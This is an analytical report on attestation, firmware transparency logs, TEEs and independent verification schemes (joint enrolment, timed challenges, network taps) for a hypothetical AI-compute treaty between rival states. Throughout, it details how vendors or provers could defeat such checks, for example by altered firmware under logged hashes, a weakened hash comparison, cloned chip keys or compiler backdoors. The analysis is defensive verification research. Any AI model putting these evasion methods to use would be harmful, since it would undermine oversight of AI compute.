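A public log would not expose altered firmware on AMD's processors, because their attestation reports identify firmware by a number instead of a hash. If AMD logged Build A from the earlier example but not the altered Build B, a chip running Build B would still report the number 24, and the verifier would match it to Build A. If the report contained a hash, AMD would have to log Build B as well, and every reader of the log would see two builds numbered 24.

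The table applies the same test to the other vendors' firmware.

| Firmware | Hash in the report? | Can outsiders examine the code? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV firmware | No | Yes, AMD has published source code |
| Intel TDX module | Yes | Yes, Intel has published source code |
| Intel microcode | No | No, Intel encrypts its updates |
| NVIDIA accelerator firmware | Yes | Mostly not |
| Apple's AI servers | Yes | Yes, as compiled code, with some source |

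AMD published source code for its SEV firmware in 2023, which lets researchers look for flaws but doesn't help a verifier identify the copy on a particular chip. Intel's TDX module is easier to check. If a state could reproduce Intel's build exactly, it could compile the module's published source and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. But that hash is only as reliable as the microcode beneath the module, which isn't hashed.

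NVIDIA's reports contain hashes, so a verifier could accept only logged hashes today if somebody kept the log. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, recommended a log of NVIDIA's reference values and certificates. The two states could start one without NVIDIA's help by regularly downloading the values from its online service and saving the signed responses. This would show whether NVIDIA had approved a hash that nobody else had seen. It would not reveal what the firmware with that hash does, because most of the code is closed.

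Unmitigated Risk found that no log of reference measurements for the rest of a server's firmware was in use at scale in April 2026, although standards for publishing the values exist. Intel shares some of its measurement methods only under a non-disclosure agreement, and Dell adds configuration data in undocumented formats. A public log is technically feasible, since Google already runs one for the system images of its Pixel phones.

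### Apple makes the chips, the software and the log

Private Cloud Compute, Apple's AI service, comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only log. A customer's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. Apple also publishes every production image, including the bootloader and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, the part of the chip that guards its keys. Both are in readable form, a first for an Apple product.

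According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency, download the files for each release and start the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. The applications run as they would on the server, but Apple adapts the start-up process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) for the virtual machine, so researchers have to study the production files to look for tampering in those parts. Apple publishes source code for only some components. It also offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for discoveries, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

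Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before publishing the image. That delay is reasonable for a consumer service but risky for a treaty. If an altered build let 100 accelerators train without being recorded, they could perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations in 90 days at full speed, more than three-quarters of the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. A verifier could refuse any firmware until its image was public, but it would then need an exception for urgent security fixes, and a compelled vendor could use the exception.

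Outsiders can check less about Apple's hardware and keys. Apple commissioned the accounting firm EY (2026) to audit how it certifies its servers, and EY concluded that the controls were effective. According to Apple's description of the process, which accompanies EY's opinion, issuing certificates requires a quorum drawn from three Apple teams, and each server must pass five checks. The ceremony software compares each server's measurements with the log. It also confirms that the offline signing equipment has issued no certificates outside a ceremony, which is how Apple would notice a certificate for an emulated server.

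These controls are good against a thief or a dishonest employee but much weaker against a government, which could give the same secret order to all three teams. EY's opinion covers the controls, not the design of the chip, and its procedures did not cover the three outside companies that provide physical security at some sites. EY also restricts use of the opinion to Apple, some security researchers and Apple's business customers, so a foreign ministry could not rely on it.

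In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was working with Google and NVIDIA to run some requests on Google Cloud, so it no longer makes every chip involved. InfoQ (2026) reports that attestation of any component that could leak user data must now rely on at least two independent vendors. An attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google could not forge the whole chain. But all three are American, so a second vendor adds little protection against the US government.

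### WhatsApp's log and its audit

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without showing the messages to Meta. The servers use AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that Meta sends the hash of each new release to Cloudflare, which adds it to a log and returns a signature. The phone won't connect to a server whose code lacks a valid signature. Eligible researchers can get the software. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private and logs only their hashes.

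Cloudflare's log does not cover the chips' firmware. The WhatsApp app contains minimum version numbers for AMD's firmware, and the server compares the accelerator's measurements with values from NVIDIA's own service. If AMD sent Meta a private build with an ordinary version number, the phone would accept it and the log would not change.

Hess and colleagues examined the system before its launch, without reviewing AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. They found 28 problems and rated eight as high severity. Several would have let a dishonest Meta engineer get around the log without touching it:

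- The server loaded some settings after the chip had measured it, and an engineer could use them to run malicious code under an approved hash.
- The hash left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. Someone in control of the host could invent a device with access to protected memory.
- Phones did not check which of Cloudflare's logs a signature came from, so they would have accepted code from an unmonitored test log.
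- Phones trusted the firmware's own claim about its version instead of the version numbers in AMD's certificate.

Meta fixed all four. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 16 problems as fully resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as unresolved, with those eight all low severity or informational. In one of the eight, the logged hash covers the contents of private files, such as models, but not their names, so an engineer could rearrange the files without changing the hash.

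A treaty's software could contain the same mistakes. A state that compiled the approved program itself could still accept a false record of training if the program read an unmeasured setting that made it skip certain jobs. Finding such gaps in WhatsApp's system took six consultants four weeks with full access to the source code.

The audit also identified reliance on Cloudflare's honesty as a weakness. Cloudflare signs each batch of entries separately and does not link it to the previous one, so Cloudflare and Meta together could show different histories to different readers. Meta's October update still describes the log as a simple list kept by a third party, not a Merkle tree. Phones currently rely on Cloudflare alone, and independent witnesses would make such deception much harder.

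After the audit, Meta began logging a hash of every AMD device certificate the service uses. This log lists chips, and their operator keeps it instead of their vendor. Hess and colleagues point out that outsiders can't use it to tell whether the chips are sound, but a future inspector could compare its fixed list with the machines. They also advised Meta against using AMD's cloud-company keys, because an attacker could extract such a key from one compromised chip that never appeared in the log.

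According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the first audit and a second by NCC Group both found that the security of the system as a whole ultimately depends on trust, including trust that Meta isn't colluding with its partners.

### Proposals from Microsoft and Google

The Code Transparency Service proposed by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft would accept entries from everybody who contributes code to a protected service. Software companies would sign a statement about each release, cloud providers would do the same for their own components, and processor makers could do so for their firmware. Before adding a statement to the log, the service would check it against a set of rules, such as requiring proof that the code came from an approved build process or that a copy of the files was stored outside the software company's control. It would then return a receipt containing an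 inclusion proof and the log's signature.

The proposal also covers chips that can't check receipts when they start up. A separate signing service would sign firmware in the form the chip expects only after checking its receipt. If the chip vendor ran this service, a compelled vendor could skip the check. If the two states ran it together, the chip itself would refuse unlogged firmware, but vendors would have to give up sole control of their signing keys or build chips that require a second signature.

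The Code Transparency Service would run inside a TEE and attest to its own code, so a vendor that could forge attestations could imitate it and issue receipts for code that broke the rules. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues respond that anyone can replay the log and find the entry that should not have passed. Replaying the log can reveal violations that a computer can check for, such as a missing build record, but it can't show that the code is harmless.

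Google's design relies more on publishing source code. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which phones send encrypted data to Google's servers for statistics or model training. A program in a TEE holds the decryption keys and releases data only to computations that the phone's policy allows. Google calls this program a ledger, but it controls access to data. The phone uses attestation to confirm that the servers run programs built from source code anyone can read.

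Eichner and colleagues divide trust between the chip manufacturer and the rest of the platform. They argue that privacy holds as long as either the manufacturer's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest. They leave physical attacks and processor flaws out of scope. This division helps phone users, because Google would need both a broken chip and dishonest operators to read their data. It doesn't help against a prover that controls both the vendor and the data centre.

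### Matching source code to shipped firmware

Publishing source code doesn't prove that the vendor compiled its release from that code. Compilers often write the date or the name of a folder into their output, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions, so two people who compile the same source may get files with different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the compiler, the settings and every outside component. Anyone can then compile the source and check whether the result's hash matches the one in the log.

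Hess and colleagues give an example of how an altered program could get past a public log. Meta's engineers manually compiled the small program that starts WhatsApp's virtual machines. That program compares 32-byte hashes of the next stages with approved values. A dishonest engineer could change it to compare only the first four bytes, then release it alongside a legitimate update. The altered program would pass every normal test, and its hash would go into the log as an approved release. The engineer would then need about 4.3 billion attempts to find a malicious file whose hash began with the right four bytes, which an ordinary computer could easily manage.

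Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its control of outside components, but the auditors found that outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which an outside company's build service compiles the code and signs a statement linking the code to the compiled result. The usual example, GitHub Actions, belongs to Microsoft, so China would still be relying on an American signature. The two states could instead run their own build service or each compile the code separately.

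A reproducible build would not expose firmware altered by the compiler, because everybody has to use the same compiler to get the same file and would therefore get the same altered firmware. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appeared in no program's source code. Two rival states would also have to examine the compiler, or test the firmware against a version built with an unrelated compiler.

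If the source is closed, researchers can still study the compiled code, and comparing each release with the one before is much easier than reading everything. If the firmware is encrypted, they can't do this. A log of encrypted files proves that all customers received the same file, but nobody outside the vendor knows what is in it. The log might not even show which code runs. Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors changed the decryption key without changing the signed file, so a log entry that covered only the signed bytes would still have matched.

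### What the log would catch

A log works best against a build meant for one customer. If the chip reports firmware hashes and the verifier accepts only logged ones, the vendor has to log the special build in public view. In 2016 Apple fought an order to write system software that would run on a single iPhone. If iPhones had refused unlogged software, Apple could have complied only by adding the build to the public log. A gag order could have silenced Apple's staff, but the entry would still have been public unless the government could also show the phone a false version of the log.

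A public log benefits the prover as much as the verifier. Before installing an update, the prover can check that other customers are receiving the same file, so a vendor on the verifier's side would struggle to secretly give it a build that copies model weights. The two states would need to forbid private builds on declared machines, or at least require the log to include each one and its image. Otherwise, a vendor could explain an entry for a private build as a fix for one customer's hardware fault.

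If a weakened release goes to all customers, the log mainly preserves evidence. Suppose a researcher discovers in 2029 that a 2027 update made a chip's random numbers predictable. The log proves that the vendor signed that exact file, when it did so and which later release removed the fault. The vendor can't replace the old download with a clean copy. Somebody must have kept the file as well as its hash, so each state should keep its own archive. The evidence wouldn't show whether the vendor weakened the update on purpose.

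The log would not reveal a withheld patch, because it lists only released updates. The states could ask vendors to log a hash of each fix as soon as they finish it, which would not reveal the code. Once the fix came out, anyone could see how long the vendor had held it back. For AMD's microcode flaw, this would have shown that some customers had the fix weeks before the public knew of the problem. A vendor could still evade the rule by leaving a fix unfinished, and it would be hard to prove that the vendor could have worked faster.

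Early publication also helps attackers, who can compare the patched firmware with the old version, find the flaw and use it on machines that haven't updated. Meta therefore holds back some files, typically for up to 90 days, when a supplier has told it about a flaw in confidence. Hess and colleagues suggest that an outside reviewer should then examine the change and publicly vouch for it. A treaty could give inspectors from both states this role, although they would then learn about unpatched flaws that their own intelligence services would like to use.

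The log can't help until somebody recognises the fault. AMD's use of a published example key went unreported for about seven years. AI tools might shorten such delays if they can analyse compiled firmware reliably. With a complete log, researchers could run each new tool over every old release. But a vendor could run the same tools before publishing and keep only the faults the tools missed. Such a fault might go unnoticed for the length of one training run, but the vendor would have to assume that a better tool would eventually find it.

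A log of firmware releases could not expose a backdoor in the chip's permanent code. Suppose that code secretly reported the approved hash whenever the firmware carried a certain mark. The prover could load marked firmware, and the verifier would receive a hash that matched the logged release. The log would be accurate, because the vendor would never have released the marked version. Outsiders have missed features in permanent code before, such as the fuses that let Shen and Qin install their own signing key on Milan chips. No later release can replace permanent code, and no log of releases includes it, so finding the backdoor would require examining the chip itself.

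## What evidence would not depend on the vendor's signature?

Public logs preserve what a vendor signs, but a compelled vendor can sign and log a false statement. A rival state therefore needs evidence that would remain reliable even if the vendor lied. Some proposals add a second signature to the vendor's. Others change where the chip's key comes from, and a few check the computation without relying on attestation.

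### Both states sign for the chip

The two states could enrol each chip jointly. Inspectors from both sides would watch technicians install the chip. The inspectors would then send it a nonce, check its report on the spot and sign a joint record. The verifier would accept reports only from enrolled chips. No published scheme appears to do this for rival states, but commercial schemes for recording who owns a server show what the record might contain.

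If inspectors enrolled each chip by its public key, they would have to return whenever an update raised the security version, because Intel and AMD chips then get a new key. Sakurai rejected keys for this reason and chose the chip's permanent identifier instead. But the vendor can certify a different key under the same identifier, which would let it impersonate an enrolled chip without having kept a copy of that chip's secret.

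A public log of device certificates would reveal a second key certified for the same device, but it would not reveal a vendor that signed with a copy of the original key. The identity keys of NVIDIA accelerators survive firmware updates, so the states could enrol each device's public key directly. A forger would then need the original private key, because the states would reject a certificate for a new one.

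The agreed software could also generate a random key during enrolment, keep it from the vendor, and use it to sign every later report. But the key would sit in a machine the prover controls, running firmware the vendor wrote, so the two could copy it if they worked together. A vendor working for the verifier would find the key harder to obtain. The extra key would therefore protect an honest prover from a false accusation more than it would protect the verifier from a cheating prover.

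### Certificates signed by the owner

The memory attacks of 2025 led companies to add owners' signatures to attestation, so that customers could tell whose server they were using. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's format. An endorsement states that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The owner or its agent signs it, not Intel. The verifier checks Intel's attestation as usual, then compares its identifier with the one in the endorsement.

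Endorsements expire, by default after five years in Intel's tool. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, so Bronk and colleagues advise owners to keep validity periods short. TEE Anchor, Sakurai's version, also works with AMD's processors and Arm's planned design, and lets owners publish their own revocation lists. A state could use such a list to reject a suspicious machine without waiting for the vendor. In tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check.

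Both schemes take the identifier from data that the vendor has vouched for. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel lists the sources for Intel's tool as device certificates, attestation reports and the manifests that Intel authenticates for multiprocessor servers. In TEE Anchor, the owner checks the vendor's certificate or the chip's report against the vendor's root key before copying out the identifier.

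If Intel certified an emulated device, the device's owner could endorse its invented identifier as easily as a real one. Under a treaty, the owner would be the prover, who would want the fake accepted. Endorsements signed by both states would block invented identifiers, but not a clone of an enrolled chip. They also would not protect an honest prover from a clone, because a forger could copy an existing endorsement and attach it to a false report.

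### A separate security chip

A second signature is harder to reuse if a second chip must produce a new one each time. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes this under the name Data Center Execution Assurance. The scheme uses the server's Trusted Platform Module, which records hashes of the software as the machine starts up and signs them. The protected virtual machine obtains one signed statement from the module and another from Intel's TDX. Some of the same hashes appear in both, so a mismatch suggests the two statements came from different machines.

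For servers whose whole software stack is untrusted, the design adds a stronger link between the security chip and the TDX report. The chip releases a signing key only if the host software started in the expected state, and the TDX report contains a hash of the matching public key. The data centre's operator certifies the chip, which gives the verifier a source of trust other than Intel.

Rezabek and colleagues still treat the processor vendor's keys as trustworthy and leave microcode backdoors out of scope. They also trust the operator not to tamper with its own hardware, because a cloud company would lose business if customers found out. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach fairly describe the design, alongside Intel's endorsements, as a response to physical attacks. In a treaty, the operator would belong to the prover, and a vendor and an operator under the same government could supply both statements.

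The verifier could improve on this by providing the security chips itself. A forger would then need a key that its own government did not control. But a security chip records only the hashes it receives, and altered firmware could send it the approved hashes. The arrangement would better protect the prover from a false accusation, because a vendor that cloned the prover's processor still couldn't produce the security chip's signature.

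### Chips that answer to different governments

Another approach is to run the same service on several vendors' chips and require the results to agree. In *Teedao*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a committee of servers that use Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese processor maker Hygon. The committee splits each secret into shares and refreshes them periodically, so shares stolen before a refresh can't be combined with shares stolen after it. The messaging service Signal already divides users' recovery secrets among several types of TEE.

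A committee of 3t + 1 servers can tolerate t dishonest ones, so four servers can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two. Xu and colleagues justify this limit by assuming that each type of chip needs a different exploit. A government that can give orders to the vendors needs no exploits, so no single government should be able to give orders to the vendors of more than t servers.

No government could then control more than t of the 3t + 1 servers, so the vendors must answer to at least four governments. Commercial TEEs don't come from that many countries. Intel and AMD are American and Hygon is Chinese. Arm is British, but no production server yet implements its design. Hygon's processors are also based on technology it licensed from AMD, so the two companies' chips may share flaws.

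Two rivals could use a simpler rule and reject any result on which an American and a Chinese chip disagree. A forger would then have to corrupt both chips, but either government could halt the process by making its own chip disagree. If each chip handled the complete data, each vendor's government might also be able to read it. Xu and colleagues avoid this by computing on secret shares of the data, which takes up to 18 per cent longer than ordinary multi-party computation. Multi-party computation is already far slower than normal computing, so the method would suit keys and small calculations but not training a large model.

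Even the committee depends partly on vendors. It expels a vulnerable machine after the vendor announces the flaw or revokes a certificate, and a compelled vendor would do neither.

### Keys that the vendor never learns

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists six things that users of current TEEs have to take on trust:

1. The design is secure.
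2. The factory built the chip to that design.
3. Nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacture.
4. Nobody can extract the secret cheaply afterwards.
5. The chip's computations don't leak data.
6. Nobody can forge its attestations.

Physically unclonable functions address the third item and part of the fourth. Two transistors with the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage because no factory can make them identical. A circuit compares many such pairs and turns the differences into a key. It regenerates the key whenever the chip is switched on, so the chip does not have to store the key permanently.

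Heat, voltage and ageing also change the result, so the circuit needs a way to correct errors. Some corrections create new weaknesses. One design makes its bits stable by deliberately breaking down one transistor in each pair, but researchers later found the broken transistors with an electron microscope and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

The protection also depends on whether the vendor is willing to alter the chip. Bellemare distinguishes a manufacturer that builds the chip correctly but tries to read its secrets from one that changes the chip. A good unclonable function would prevent the first from cloning the chip. The second could replace the circuit with one that calculates the key from the serial number by a secret formula. The chip would behave normally, and the manufacturer could compute the chip's key at any time. Either manufacturer could still certify an emulated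 device.

Bellemare suggests that a chip's key might depend on its entire circuitry, so that any alteration would change the key. No current accelerator works this way. Inspectors could instead examine the chips. Researchers have found malicious circuits by comparing electron microscope images of chips with their designs, but this usually destroys the chip. Inspectors could therefore test a random sample and accept the rest if the sample passes. At about $31,000 per H100, the price Scher and colleagues give, a sample of 300 would cost more than $9 million. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are still at an early stage.

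### Open designs

Inspectors can compare a chip with its design only if they have the design. OpenTitan, a security chip, and Caliptra, a security block that companies can build into their own processors and accelerators, both have open designs. Gloria Z notes that open designs have already reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

An open security block would let both states study how a chip stores its key and signs reports. But the company that makes the finished chip would still certify the key. The rest of the accelerator could also remain closed and might pass the open block a false measurement.

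Opening the whole accelerator is much further off. Bellemare lists open foundry design kits for processes between 90 and 180 nanometres, many generations behind the one TSMC uses for the H100. Companies would also have to publish designs they consider their most valuable secrets.

### Timed challenges

An emulated device can copy a chip's signature but not its speed. Suppose a verifier gives every declared accelerator a calculation of 10¹⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish in 10 seconds, while a server processor that performs 10¹³ would need almost 17 minutes, so the verifier could tell them apart without a certificate.

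If 100 of 10,000 chips are fakes, however, the other 9,900 could share the extra calculations and finish in 10.1 seconds, a delay that ordinary variation might hide. The verifier could make sharing harder by first filling every accelerator's memory with random data that can't be compressed. It would then ask for pieces of that data, or for calculations that use it, by a deadline. The real chips would have no room for the fakes' data, which would have to be stored somewhere slower.

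Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A well-tuned connection could measure that difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on a data centre's network can tell one server's memory from another's. Accelerators are harder to tell apart because they have very fast links to their neighbours.

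The verifier also has to use its own clock. In SAGE, an earlier system that Cankaya describes, an SGX enclave on the same machine times the graphics processor. That is convenient for a cloud customer, but the evidence would then depend on Intel's signature. The TrustCheckpoints system instead uses an external microcontroller with its own link to the device, and a state could supply that microcontroller itself.

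Filling the main and accelerator memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, by Cankaya's estimate, and filling their disks takes hours. A weekly half-hour memory test would use about 0.3 per cent of the site's time. It would also erase any secret model in memory, so a prover would have to hide a copy elsewhere before each test. Between tests, though, genuine chips could do whatever their firmware allowed.

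### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya's main proposal checks the work instead of the chip. Inspectors first enclose a group of accelerators, perhaps a few hundred, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. The evidence then passes through five stages:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, calculates hashes of everything that passes. The tap has a fixed function and runs no software that an attacker could replace.
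2. Both states receive the hashes through a fibre that splits the light. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the verifier's tap has sent out nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
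5. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, check the hashes, repeat the computation and look for forbidden work. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

A false device certificate wouldn't help the prover here, because no stage uses one. The prover committed to the hashes before it knew which ones the verifier would pick, so it can't invent more innocent-looking data afterwards.

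The computers in the room need not be powerful. A small machine that one state trusts could send the inputs to an ordinary accelerator, withhold the prover's claimed result and compare the two results itself. A backdoored accelerator would then lack the result it needed to fake. However, the prover supplies the inputs and settings, and could hide the claimed result in them for a backdoored chip to read. Each state should therefore repeat the work on accelerators from its own vendors.

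Checking the work by repeating it on a different kind of chip is difficult because different chips round numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. Cankaya has written software that imitates the original chip's rounding and has tested it on a model with four billion parameters. The software is a slow proof of concept, but the verifier would need to repeat only a small sample of the work.

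Training is harder to monitor with taps than answering users' requests. A large training run spreads over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. Inspectors would have to either enclose the entire cluster, in which case the taps would miss most of the run, or monitor the much faster connections inside it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is still testing whether taps can work on those connections.

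The prover might also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to limit such leaks to below a few kilobits per second, since preventing them completely would be much harder. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take more than 250 years to leave the enclosure, but a small set of instructions could still get in.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A verifier using 100 of a fleet's 200,000 accelerators could check about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. These proofs don't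 yet reproduce the accelerators' exact rounding.

### Should rivals try to build a chip they both trust?

Cankaya advises against putting much effort into this. Researchers have shown that a factory can add a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change, which undermines the imaging that Bellemare proposes. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Any new accelerator would also take years to reach data centres.

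Gloria Z argues for open hardware. People who distrust each other already share open encryption methods and the Linux kernel, because everyone can inspect them. Companies that sell private AI services have a commercial reason to make hardware easier to audit, whereas a treaty would need funding for special monitoring equipment. Gloria Z admits having been pessimistic about open chips until companies began to support projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

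The comparison with software is limited because anyone can compile open source code and compare the result with the version in use, but nobody can do that with a finished chip. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing remains opaque, and that an auditor admitted to the factory would become one more party to trust. Cankaya's advice is therefore more convincing for an agreement that has to work within a few years. Open designs would still be useful for simple parts, such as the taps, where inspectors have less to examine.

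### Costs and gaps

The approaches differ widely in cost, and the cheapest ones mostly help against outsiders.

| Evidence | If the vendor lies | Cost and readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint enrolment | Blocks new fake devices, but not clones | Inspectors at every installation; no known trial | Vendors with copies of device secrets |
| Owner's certificate | Fails if the owner cooperates | Milliseconds per check; tools available | Identifier comes from vendor-backed data |
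| Separate security chip | Helps if the verifier controls the chip | About half a second per signature; prototype on Intel TDX | Altered firmware can send it false hashes |
| Chips from several vendors | Holds if enough vendors answer to other governments | Prototype | Too slow for training large models |
| Unclonable keys | Block clones if the chip is honestly built | In use in small devices, not in AI accelerators | Altered chips and keys certified on a laptop |
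| Timed challenges | Hold if the verifier owns the clock | Minutes to hours of lost computing; early experiments | Work done between challenges |
| Taps and recomputation | Hold | Target below 10 per cent of hardware cost; no complete system | Training traffic and chips outside the enclosure |

The prover who moved 100 accelerators to an undeclared building could exploit several of these gaps at once. If the vendor had retained the accelerators' secrets, clones would pass joint enrolment and the owner's certificates would match. A timed challenge would have to detect a 1 per cent shortfall. The taps monitor only the declared site, so they would miss the hidden work. The prover would still have to get about 13 servers past the guards and cameras that Cankaya's design relies on to record everyone who enters or leaves.
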